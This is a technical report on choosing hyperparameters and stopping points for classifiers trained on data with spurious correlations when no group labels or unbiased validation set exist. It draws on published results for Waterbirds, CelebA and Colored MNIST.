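# Model selection and early stopping when the bias is unknown and no unbiased validation set exists

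## The selection problem and its terms

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer picks one of the many models that training produced. Developers usually keep the model that scores best on examples held back from training. This works if those examples resemble the ones the model will meet in use. But if the held-back examples contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, a model that relies on the pattern scores well on both, and the developer can't detect this reliance from the score.

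The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds against forest. Landbirds are also much more common, so the four combinations of bird and background differ greatly in size. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 (73%) show landbirds on land and only 56 (about 1%) show waterbirds on land. A classifier that labelled each bird by its background alone would get 95% of these images right, but would misclassify all 56 waterbirds on land and every landbird on water.

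The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, or bias, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where people will use the model. This report uses "bias" only in this sense.

### Training a model and choosing one

A neural network classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training repeats one small step many times. The program runs a batch of labelled examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and aims at the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

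$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac{L_1(\theta)+L_2(\theta)+\cdots+L_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters and $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. Every example has equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total weight.

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer has to fix before training because this process does not learn them. One is the learning rate, the size of each step. A learning-rate schedule changes that size during training, usually from larger steps to smaller ones, either on a fixed timetable or whenever a monitored number stops improving. Another hyperparameter is the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large parameter values and can keep the network from fitting every training example exactly. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues tried a learning rate of 0.001 with a penalty strength of 0.0001, and a rate of 0.00001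 with a strength of 1.0. Developers don't know the right pair in advance, so they try several and compare the results.

A fair comparison needs examples that the network has not trained on, so developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, rank the candidates on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen candidate will do. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images.

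The number of candidates grows quickly, because a single run passes through many usable states. A checkpoint is the saved state of a model at one point in training. Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, when a monitored number stops improving. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained models on Waterbirds for up to 300 epochs under three pairs of learning rate and penalty strength. With one checkpoint per epoch, even that modest search yields 900 candidates. Choosing among them amounts to

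$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta\,\in\,\text{candidates}} S(\theta;D_{\text{val}})$$

where $D_{\text{val}}$ is the validation set and $S$ is the selection criterion, the number that ranks hyperparameter settings and checkpoints. The hyperparameter search, early stopping and any schedule that reacts to validation results may all depend on the same $S$, so a fault in it can spread to all of them.

### Groups and two kinds of accuracy

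The label is $y$ and the spurious feature is $a$. A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of the two, $g=(y,a)$, such as waterbirds on land. A group label records which group an example belongs to. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) divides examples more coarsely into two categories, using a rule that predicts the label from the spurious feature alone. Examples that the rule classifies correctly are bias-aligned, and examples that it misclassifies are bias-conflicting. In Waterbirds, the bias-conflicting examples are the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water, together 5% of the training images.

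Nam and colleagues concluded that a spurious correlation does harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. They worked with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. They trained a network to name the digit on data in which 99% of the images were bias-aligned, meaning that the digit had its usual colour, then tested it on images where colour and digit were unrelated. Its accuracy was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased images. When a network had to name the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading feature, accuracy stayed at 99.97%.

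Let $\text{Acc}_g$ be the share of examples in group $g$ that a model classifies correctly, and $\pi_g$ the share of all examples that belong to $g$. Then

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g}\pi_g\,\text{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\text{Acc}_g$$

Liu and colleagues' results for an ERM model on Waterbirds show how far apart the two can lie.

| Group | Share of training images | Test accuracy |
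|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 72.6% |

These accuracies average 97.3% when weighted by the groups' shares, and the worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. If the model had misclassified every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would still have been about 96.5%. Some authors also report group-balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which is 85.4% here.

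Small groups matter because they may be more common in use than in training. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem using two distributions. Training and validation examples come from one, and the examples the model meets in use come from another, in which all combinations of label and spurious feature are equally common. Only the proportions of the groups differ, so a waterbird on land looks the same in both distributions. A biased validation set is held-out data with the same spurious correlation as the training data.

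The official Waterbirds validation set is not biased in this sense. Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds in the validation and test images, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They stressed that splitting the available data at random would produce a skewed validation set. At the training proportions, 1,199 validation images would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and misclassifying one of them would lower that group's accuracy by about 7 points. An experiment that tunes on the official set therefore uses unbiased data, even if it never uses group labels.

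### GroupDRO and the recurring datasets

The usual point of comparison for ERM is group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, which needs a group label on every training example. It minimises the average loss of whichever labelled group is doing worst:

$$J_{\text{GroupDRO}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\;\frac{\sum_{i\in g}L_i(\theta)}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, each group has a weight that rises when its loss is high, and the weight scales the parameter updates from that group's examples.

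Even with complete labels, GroupDRO's performance depends on its hyperparameters. Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO and ERM both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard settings on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The networks had fitted nearly every training image, which left almost no loss in any group for GroupDRO to act on. With a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, GroupDRO reached 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%.

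Much of this literature uses CelebA, usually to classify whether a person is blond. The spurious feature is gender, and the smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. ERM errs far more often on this group than on the others. Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and at least 89% of every other group.

Colored MNIST exists in several versions. The version used by Nam and colleagues has ten digits, and as the share of bias-aligned training images rises from 95% to 99.5%, ERM's accuracy on unbiased images drops from 77.6% to 35.3%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 10.1% for ERM at a correlation of 95%, but this figure is not comparable with the others because it uses a different version of the dataset and a different metric.

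CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, and the task is to decide whether each one is toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of one or more of eight demographic identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each class gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Liu and colleagues treat the dataset as a case of spurious correlation. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets, instead classifies it as a case of uneven numbers of examples per class and per identity, so a method that works on Waterbirds may not work on CivilComments.

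Liu and colleagues compared ERM and GroupDRO on three of these datasets, taking the GroupDRO figures for Waterbirds and CelebA from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | GroupDRO: average | GroupDRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

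GroupDRO's average accuracy is a few points lower than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy is 12 to 42 points higher. The ERM columns also depend on group labels, because Liu and colleagues selected the ERM models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with those labels. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model for Waterbirds, trained to the end under standard settings, had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

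### How much the practitioner knows

Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which a developer may have for all of the data, some of it or none. If both the training and validation examples have group labels, the developer can run GroupDRO as designed. If only the validation examples have them, the training method must work without group labels, but the developer can still choose hyperparameters and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy. If neither set has them, the developer can't run GroupDRO or select by worst-group accuracy. This report covers this last setting, which Yang and colleagues call "the hardest but the most realistic one".

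The labels may be missing for several reasons. Annotators can't label a spurious correlation that nobody has noticed. For CivilComments, they would have to mark every identity mentioned in every comment. Tsirigotis and colleagues add that privacy rules can prevent access to sensitive attributes and that annotators have their own biases.

Many methods presented as working without group labels still need them for validation. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains an ordinary model for a limited time, then trains a second one that gives extra weight to the examples the first got wrong. Neither stage uses group labels, but Liu and colleagues tuned everything, including the length of the first stage, on group-labelled validation data, and they report that worst-group accuracy drops sharply without it. Kumar (2026) points out in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that methods relying on signals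 from early training have the same dependence, because they require finding the right epoch at which to intervene, typically with group-labelled validation data. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that needing group labels for validation defeats the purpose of having an algorithm discover the groups.

Whether a method is described as needing bias labels can depend on who ran it. Learning from Failure trains one network to rely on the bias and a second to correct for it, and Nam and colleagues presented it as needing no supervision on the bias. Liu and colleagues later tuned it with validation group labels and obtained worst-group accuracies of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a generative remedy for spurious correlations, reports the same two figures in a results table and lists the method under "labels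 in val".

Methods also differ in how they use validation labels. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, separate methods that use the labelled validation set only for model selection from methods that also train on it. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is of the second kind, since it retrains the last layer of a finished network on a group-balanced part of the labelled data. Yet Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list DFR next to JTT as a method that drops training labels but relies on validation labels. Readers of such tables therefore have to check whether a method used the validation labels only for selection or also for training.

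Without group labels, GroupDRO can only treat each class as a group. In experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 67.3%, compared with 86.5% with human group labels. Some methods are said to need no group labels. Garg and colleagues name two, GEORGE, which clusters a trained model's internal features, and ExMap, which clusters its explanation heatmaps. The resulting clusters serve as proxy groups, which are groups guessed by an algorithm and used in place of group labels. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, still listed mitigation without group labels as an open challenge.

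In benchmark experiments, researchers who withhold group labels from training and model selection still use them on the test set to check whether they chose a good model. A practitioner without group labels cannot run that check.

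## How biased validation data favour biased models

Developers without group labels usually rank candidate models by average accuracy on the validation set. If that set is biased, the more biased model may rank first, depending on how many bias-conflicting examples the set contains and how the models' accuracies differ on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples.

### The break-even share

Suppose that 5% of the validation examples are bias-conflicting and that the search has left two models to choose from. Model A relies heavily on the spurious feature. It classifies 99% of the bias-aligned examples correctly but only 10% of the bias-conflicting ones. Model B relies on the feature much less and gets 92% and 85% right. Their average accuracies are

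$$\text{A: }0.95\times 99\%+0.05\times 10\%=94.55\%$$

$$\text{B: }0.95\times 92\%+0.05\times 85\%=91.65\%$$

Model A's average accuracy is 2.9 points higher than model B's, although A misclassifies nine in ten of the conflicting examples. If both kinds of example were equally common, A would be right 54.5% of the time and B 88.5%.

For the general case, let $r$ be the share of conflicting examples in the validation set. Let $u$ be A's lead over B on aligned examples, here 7 points, and $v$ be B's lead over A on conflicting examples, here 75 points. A's lead in average accuracy is then $(1-r)u-rv$, which falls to zero at

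$$r^{*}=\frac{u}{u+v}=\frac{7}{7+75}\approx 8.5\%$$

The developer picks A when the share of conflicting examples is smaller and B when it is larger. Conflicting examples make up 5% of the Waterbirds training images, so a validation set split off at random from those images would favour A.

The same condition limits how much accuracy model B can lose on aligned examples and still have the higher average accuracy, and this limit tightens as the bias in the data becomes more severe. B must lose less than $r/(1-r)$ points on aligned examples for every point it gains on conflicting ones. When 5% of the examples are conflicting, that is one point for every 19 gained, so a gain of 75 points allows a loss of at most 3.9. At 1% the limit is about 0.8 points, and at 0.5% it is below 0.4.

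A larger validation set from the same source would not help, because it would make both averages more precise and the developer would pick A more reliably.

This applies when each of two models is more accurate on a different kind of example. If one model is better on both kinds, average accuracy ranks it first whatever the share of each kind. A developer can therefore use average accuracy to reject networks that have learned little. It misleads when the candidates differ mainly in how much they rely on the bias, which is the difference debiasing methods aim to create.

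*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one of two reasons why selection without group labels is hard. The other is that average validation accuracy can dip temporarily as a network unlearns the bias, so early stopping can end training too soon.

### The Align-Conflict score

*Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) first reviewed the papers behind four earlier debiasing methods. Three of them, including the one on Learning from Failure, did not specify a method for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints. The fourth used a validation set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples. Building such a set requires knowing which examples are aligned and which are conflicting, and it takes conflicting examples away from the training set, where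 they are already scarce.

Lee and colleagues proposed leaving the validation set biased and changing the criterion. Their Align-Conflict score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples:

$$\text{AC}=\frac{2\cdot\text{Acc}_{\text{aligned}}\cdot\text{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{aligned}}+\text{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}}}$$

The harmonic mean does not depend on the share $r$. It stays close to the smaller of its two terms, so a model can't make up for failure on one kind of example with success on the other. On this measure, model A scores 18.2% and model B scores 88.4%.

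They then tuned nine methods, including an ordinary network with no debiasing, first by average validation accuracy and then by the Align-Conflict score. They built versions of each dataset with different shares of conflicting examples, and in each version the validation set had about the same share as the training set. One dataset, BFFHQ, consists of portraits that the network has to classify as young or old. Most of the young faces are women and most of the old ones are men. The table gives accuracy on the conflicting test images, averaged over the nine methods.

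| Dataset | Conflicting share | Tuned by average accuracy | Tuned by Align-Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 33.3% | 52.1% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 42.8% | 61.1% |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 65.1% | 69.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 24.3% | 35.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 76.2% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds, changing the criterion raised accuracy on conflicting images by almost 19 points at a share of 0.5%, and by nearly 5 points at 20%. It still helped at 20%, which is far above the break-even share of models A and B, because the break-even share depends on the candidate models. The Waterbirds test set in this experiment has as many aligned as conflicting images, so the accuracy on aligned images can be calculated from the published numbers. At a share of 0.5%, it dropped by about 7.6 points, from 88.2% to 80.7%, while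 accuracy on conflicting images rose by 18.8 points. These differences give a break-even share near 29%, and the same calculation at 20% gives about 27%. The figures are averages over nine methods, so the calculation is rough, but it explains why selection by average accuracy still favoured the more biased models when a fifth of the images were conflicting.

On BFFHQ at 0.5%, the two criteria led to almost the same result. The validation set contained only 10 conflicting images, so the score was noisy. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the corresponding Waterbirds set had only 6 and the score helped a great deal there. More likely, the BFFHQ search produced few, if any, good models for either criterion to select. Even after tuning by the Align-Conflict score, all nine methods got between 47% and 55% of the conflicting BFFHQ images right, whereas on Waterbirds they ranged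 from 37% to 78%.

The score can't be used when the bias is unknown, because somebody has to mark every validation image as aligned or conflicting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this labelling as a limitation, and point out that annotating a validation set is far less work than annotating the training data. For a developer who doesn't know what the bias is, their experiment is useful mainly as an estimate of how much performance is lost by selecting models on average accuracy.

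### The Price of Unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues put that loss into a single number for each method. Take a grid $\Gamma$ of hyperparameter settings, train a model with each setting $\gamma$, and let $\text{WGA}(\gamma)$ be its worst-group accuracy on the test set. Let $\gamma_{\text{acc}}$ be the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. The Price of Unawareness is

$$\text{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\text{WGA}(\gamma)}{\text{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{acc}})}$$

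The ratio can't be lower than 1. A value of 1 means that choosing by average accuracy gives the setting in the grid with the highest worst-group accuracy. A value of 1.5 means that the best setting's worst-group accuracy was 1.5 times that of the setting the developer would have picked.

They computed the ratio for ERM and for three debiasing methods that use no group labels in training: JTT, Learning from Failure and MaskTune. MaskTune trains an ordinary network, masks the parts of each image that the network relies on most, and trains it for one more epoch on the masked images so that it might learn other features. For ERM on photographs, the grid had eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay (the $\ell_2$ penalty). JTT had 25 combinations of first-stage length and extra weight on misclassified examples. The other two methods each had one hyperparameter to vary. They trained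 each configuration with three random seeds.

The datasets included two sets of coloured digits, Even-Odd and a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST. In Even-Odd, the network classifies digits as odd or even, and colour agrees with the answer in 99% of images. In Colored MNIST, the correlation is 98%. BAR contains photographs of people performing six actions, each mostly in one typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. It has no group labels, so worst-class accuracy replaces worst-group accuracy. The search on CelebA used 15% of the training images to limit computation.

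| Method | Even-Odd | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Learning from Failure | 5.26 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| JTT | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| MaskTune | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.53 | 1.07 | 2.39 |

In 14 of the 15 cases, the ratio of the best worst-group accuracy in the grid to that of the model selected by average accuracy was above 1 for the debiasing methods. For JTT on Waterbirds, the selected model had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, and the ratio implies that another setting in the grid reached about 60%.

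The ratio measures how well a developer can choose within a grid, not how good the models in the grid are. ERM has ratios close to 1 almost everywhere because no setting did much better than the one selected, yet the selected model had a worst-group accuracy of only 44.9% on Waterbirds. The highest ratio in the table, 5.26, is inflated by a small denominator. It belongs to Learning from Failure on Even-Odd, where worst-group accuracy was 3.0% at the selected setting and 2.7% on average over the grid, so the method failed at almost every setting.

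The ratios may overstate the harm from selecting models with a biased criterion, because the numerator takes the best result on the test set itself. Part of that result is luck, and a developer with group labels on a small validation set couldn't count on matching it. The ratios may also understate the harm, because the biased criterion had already influenced every model in the grid. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues stopped each run early on validation accuracy, and for the debiasing methods they fixed the learning rate and weight decay at the values that gave ERM the best validation accuracy. They also dropped settings with a worst-group accuracy of zero, which would have made the ratio infinite. The ratios therefore measure only the harm from the final choice among settings.

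### Selection compared with a random pick

A developer could also pick a setting from the grid at random instead of searching. The expected worst-group accuracy is then the mean over all settings, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report alongside the selected model's accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds: selected | Waterbirds: mean | CelebA: selected | CelebA: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 27.2% | 34.8% | 24.5% |
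| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 51.7% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 37.8% | 41.1% |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 37.0% | 29.9% |

For JTT on Waterbirds, training models with 25 settings and keeping the most accurate one gave a result 5 points worse than picking one at random. For MaskTune, the result was 11 points worse. For ERM, keeping the most accurate model improved the result by almost 18 points over a random pick.

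The likely explanation is that the grids vary different settings. ERM's grid varies the learning rate and weight decay, and some combinations probably leave the network undertrained or over-regularised, so that it does poorly on both aligned and conflicting examples. Selecting by average accuracy correctly rules these out. The grids for the debiasing methods keep a learning rate and weight decay that already suit ERM and vary only the settings that control debiasing. Changing these settings to improve accuracy on conflicting examples tends to reduce it on aligned ones. When only 5% of the validation examples are conflicting, selecting by average accuracy therefore favours the setting that debiases least.

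The settings chosen for Learning from Failure fit this account. The method uses the mistakes of a bias-reliant helper network to identify bias-conflicting examples. A number $q$ between 0 and 1 controls how strongly training pushes the helper towards the bias, and as $q$ approaches 0 the helper becomes an ordinary network. From a grid running from 0.05 to 0.95, selection by validation accuracy chose 0.05 on Colored MNIST, Even-Odd, Waterbirds and CelebA. The best values on the test set were 0.75 on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, 0.5 on CelebA and 0.1 on Even-Odd. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that if any setting makes a debiasing method behave like ERM, selection by average accuracy will probably choose it.

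On Waterbirds, with groups weighted by their training shares, MaskTune had the highest average test accuracy at 98.2%, followed by JTT, ERM, Learning from Failure and, at 97.2%, GroupDRO, which was tuned with group labels. The order reversed for worst-group accuracy, which varied far more, from 35.7% for MaskTune to 68.5% for GroupDRO. JTT and ERM were too close together on both measures for their order to mean much.

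Selection helped on the digit datasets, where the selected setting beat the mean for all three debiasing methods. MaskTune gained most, with 72.8% for the selected setting against a mean of 39.1% on Even-Odd. On Colored MNIST it scored 13.9% against 6.6%, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the low scores to masks that remove features the task requires. If the mask removes the digit, the network does badly on every group, so the failure shows up in average accuracy. On the three photographic datasets, selection did worse than the mean in seven of nine cases, sometimes by less than a point.

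### Published scores that depend on group labels

The reputation of the debiasing methods in these tables rests on much higher numbers. Liu and colleagues tuned three methods both ways and reported the worst-group test accuracy for each. One of them, CVaR DRO, minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest current loss.

| Method | Waterbirds: tuned by average | Waterbirds: tuned by worst group | CelebA: tuned by average | CelebA: tuned by worst group |
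|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels in the validation set, the scores drop by 14 to 53 points. Liu and colleagues observed that tuning by average accuracy typically led to a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and more epochs of training. Both changes let the network fit every training example. The training loss is then almost zero, so giving some examples extra weight has little effect. The same thing happened to GroupDRO under standard settings.

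*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on CelebA twice, once with validation group labels allowed and once without. With the labels, Learning from Failure has a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% and JTT 81.5%. Without them, the two have 24.4% and 40.6%, both below ERM's 47.7%. Arefin and colleagues took the lower figures from the paper that introduced MaskTune, and they are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, so the contrast does not come from a second experiment.

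The average accuracies in that second comparison, 85.1% for Learning from Failure and 88.0% for JTT, are the ones Liu and colleagues reported for models tuned by worst-group accuracy. Each row therefore seems to combine the worst-group accuracy of one model with the average accuracy of another. A reader could wrongly conclude that JTT does badly on both measures when tuned by average accuracy, although such tuning should keep the average high.

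Dependence on group labels for validation is common. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list 15 methods by other researchers that train without group labels, and nine of them need the labels for validation. The practice continued after 2024. In 2026, *SAGE* reprinted scores for Learning from Failure that came from tuning with group labels. Tuning by average accuracy would have given 44.1% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA.

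*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, another recent paper, uses group labels even earlier, in a training loss that requires the group of every example. It reports worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Its results for competing methods on these datasets come from three earlier papers, which readers must consult to learn how each model was selected. The worst-group accuracy of ERM on Waterbirds is 69.1% in its table, but 72.6% in Liu and colleagues and 44.9% in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. Selection accounts for only part of this spread, because the networks and training schedules also differ.

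Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, audited seven methods and objected that papers commonly report results for hyperparameters tuned on data distributed like the test set. In most applications the developer doesn't know that distribution. To see how much the choice mattered, they ranked models by a family of criteria in which a number $\alpha$ sets the weight of each group:

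$$\text{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g \pi_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g \pi_g^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the training data. At $\alpha=1$ the formula gives ordinary average accuracy on biased data, and at $\alpha=0$ all groups count equally. Negative values give rare groups more weight than common ones, and values above 1 exaggerate the bias. If the two groups are the aligned and conflicting examples, a modest shift of weight towards the conflicting examples switches the choice from model A to model B, at an $\alpha$ of about 0.8.

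For each method they trained networks with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and selected among them at seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. On CelebA, the accuracy on blond men varied most with $\alpha$ for three methods that use bias labels in training, including GroupDRO. A method can therefore depend on the validation criterion even when its training set has bias labels. Accuracy hardly varied for two other methods, but they were no better than ordinary training. As with ERM's Price of Unawareness, results can be stable simply because the grid contains no good model.

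Shrestha and colleagues also failed to reproduce the published CelebA result for Learning from Failure. The original paper fixed the bias-amplifying setting at 0.7 without explaining how to tune it. When Shrestha's team used that value, they got 86% of the rarest group right but did poorly on the others, and 0.1 gave the best mean over groups. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later found that 0.5 worked best on their smaller version of CelebA. A developer therefore can't safely reuse a value from another paper, even on the same dataset.

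The audit ends with a request that authors disclose whether they selected models on the test distribution and also compare methods under other distributions. The audit's own main results come from models tuned by the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which also requires group labels.

### The leak in the Waterbirds validation set

Group information can affect which model is chosen even when nobody consults a group label during tuning. The official Waterbirds validation set is balanced, with $r$ at 50%, so a developer using plain average accuracy would choose model B over model A. That choice still depends on group information, because the people who built the set needed to know each image's background to balance it.

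Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed the advantage by weighting each validation image according to its group's share of the training data. The criterion becomes

$$S=\sum_g \pi_g^{\text{train}}\,\text{Acc}_g^{\text{val}}$$

so that the conflicting images together count for 5% again. The correction requires group labels, which a researcher working on a benchmark has, and uses them to simulate a developer who has none. The simulation is not exact. The balanced set contains far more waterbirds on land than the 14 or so in a random split of the same size, so the reweighted average is less noisy than the number a real developer would see.

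No experiment here isolates the effect of the leak, but some results are consistent with it. Arefin and colleagues' method, CoBalT, reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds whether they stopped training by average validation accuracy or used human group labels. On CelebA, where the validation set isn't balanced as it is in Waterbirds, using average accuracy instead of group labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.0% to 81.1%.

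MaskTune's reported results on Waterbirds differ even more. Arefin and colleagues list it at 86.4% among the methods that use no group labels, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured 35.7% with the reweighted criterion. The leak can't explain the whole gap. MaskTune's Price of Unawareness implies that even the best threshold in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' grid reached only about 54%, and they trained a smaller network than the one that reached 86.4%.

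Published hyperparameters can also carry information from group labels. Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to find that JTT works well on Waterbirds when its first stage lasts between 40 and 60 epochs. A researcher who adopts 50 epochs as a default and then reports results "without group labels" has used the labels indirectly. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran their own search instead of reusing published settings, although they still took the range of values to try from the original papers. A developer working on a new dataset with an unknown bias has no tuned value to reuse and can't be sure that the range contains a good one.

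## When to stop training

A network learns some features faster than others, so how much it relies on the bias changes during training. The choice of when to stop therefore affects how biased the final model is.

### What a network learns first

Nam and colleagues found that a bias does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature. They also plotted the training loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples in Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each kind of object usually comes with its own kind of corruption, such as fog or blur. The loss on aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose and began to fall only when the aligned loss was near zero. When the network had to name the colour or corruption instead of the digit or object, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

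We would expect the early rise if the network has learned the colours. At the start, it gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, so it starts at about 2.3. If the network then learns that red usually means 3, it may give a red 7 only a 0.1% chance of being a 7, which raises the loss on that image to 6.9.

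The later fall is related to how strongly each example affects the updates. Under cross-entropy, an example pushes the network's output towards the correct label with a force proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that label. If 5% of the examples are conflicting, and $p$ has reached 0.99 on the aligned examples and 0.01 on the conflicting ones, the aligned examples push with a total force of $0.95\times 0.01=0.0095$. The conflicting ones push with $0.05\times 0.99=0.0495$, about five times as much, so they drive most of the training from this point on.

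The same order appears in medical images. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes networks trained on X-rays whose source was correlated with the diagnosis. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the source, but one trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of learning the diagnosis.

A network can lower its loss on the conflicting examples by learning the intended feature, which also helps it with new conflicting examples, or by memorising the individual training examples, which doesn't. Training loss ends near zero either way. Pezeshki and colleagues describe how networks trained on Waterbirds commonly classify most of the images by background and memorise the remaining few. Their ERM model got only 61% of the worst group right on new images, but a classifier using the background alone would get none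 of them right, so the model must also have learned something about the birds.

### The dip in validation accuracy

Stopping early is risky if the network learns the intended feature late. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tracked a ResNet-34, a standard image network, as it trained on Waterbirds. For part of the run, accuracy on conflicting validation images kept rising while accuracy on aligned images and average accuracy both fell. Aligned accuracy later recovered. They interpret that part of the run as the network unlearning its reliance on the background.

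Developers often use a patience rule, which stops training when the monitored metric has not improved for a set number of epochs and keeps the best checkpoint. The dip can mislead this rule, as some invented figures show for a validation set with 5% conflicting images.

| Stage | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dip | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |
| During the dip | 95% | 70% | 93.8% |
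| After the dip | 97% | 70% | 95.7% |

The last model has the highest average accuracy and the highest accuracy on conflicting images. But if the dip lasts longer than the patience, training stops before producing that model, and the developer keeps the first checkpoint. A longer patience would solve the problem here, but not if aligned accuracy recovered only to 96%, because the average would then be 94.7% and the first checkpoint would still rank highest. A learning-rate schedule that reacts to validation accuracy can also go wrong during the dip.

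The evidence for the dip comes from one kind of network on one dataset. It shows that a patience rule can stop too soon, but not how often this happens or how long a dip usually lasts.

### When longer training does not help

In an ordinary run, a patience rule can end training before the network has learned the intended feature at all. In the tuning results of Liu and colleagues in the previous section, selection by average accuracy led to longer training instead. The two findings are compatible because those results concern methods that give extra weight to some examples, and a long run can undo that correction.

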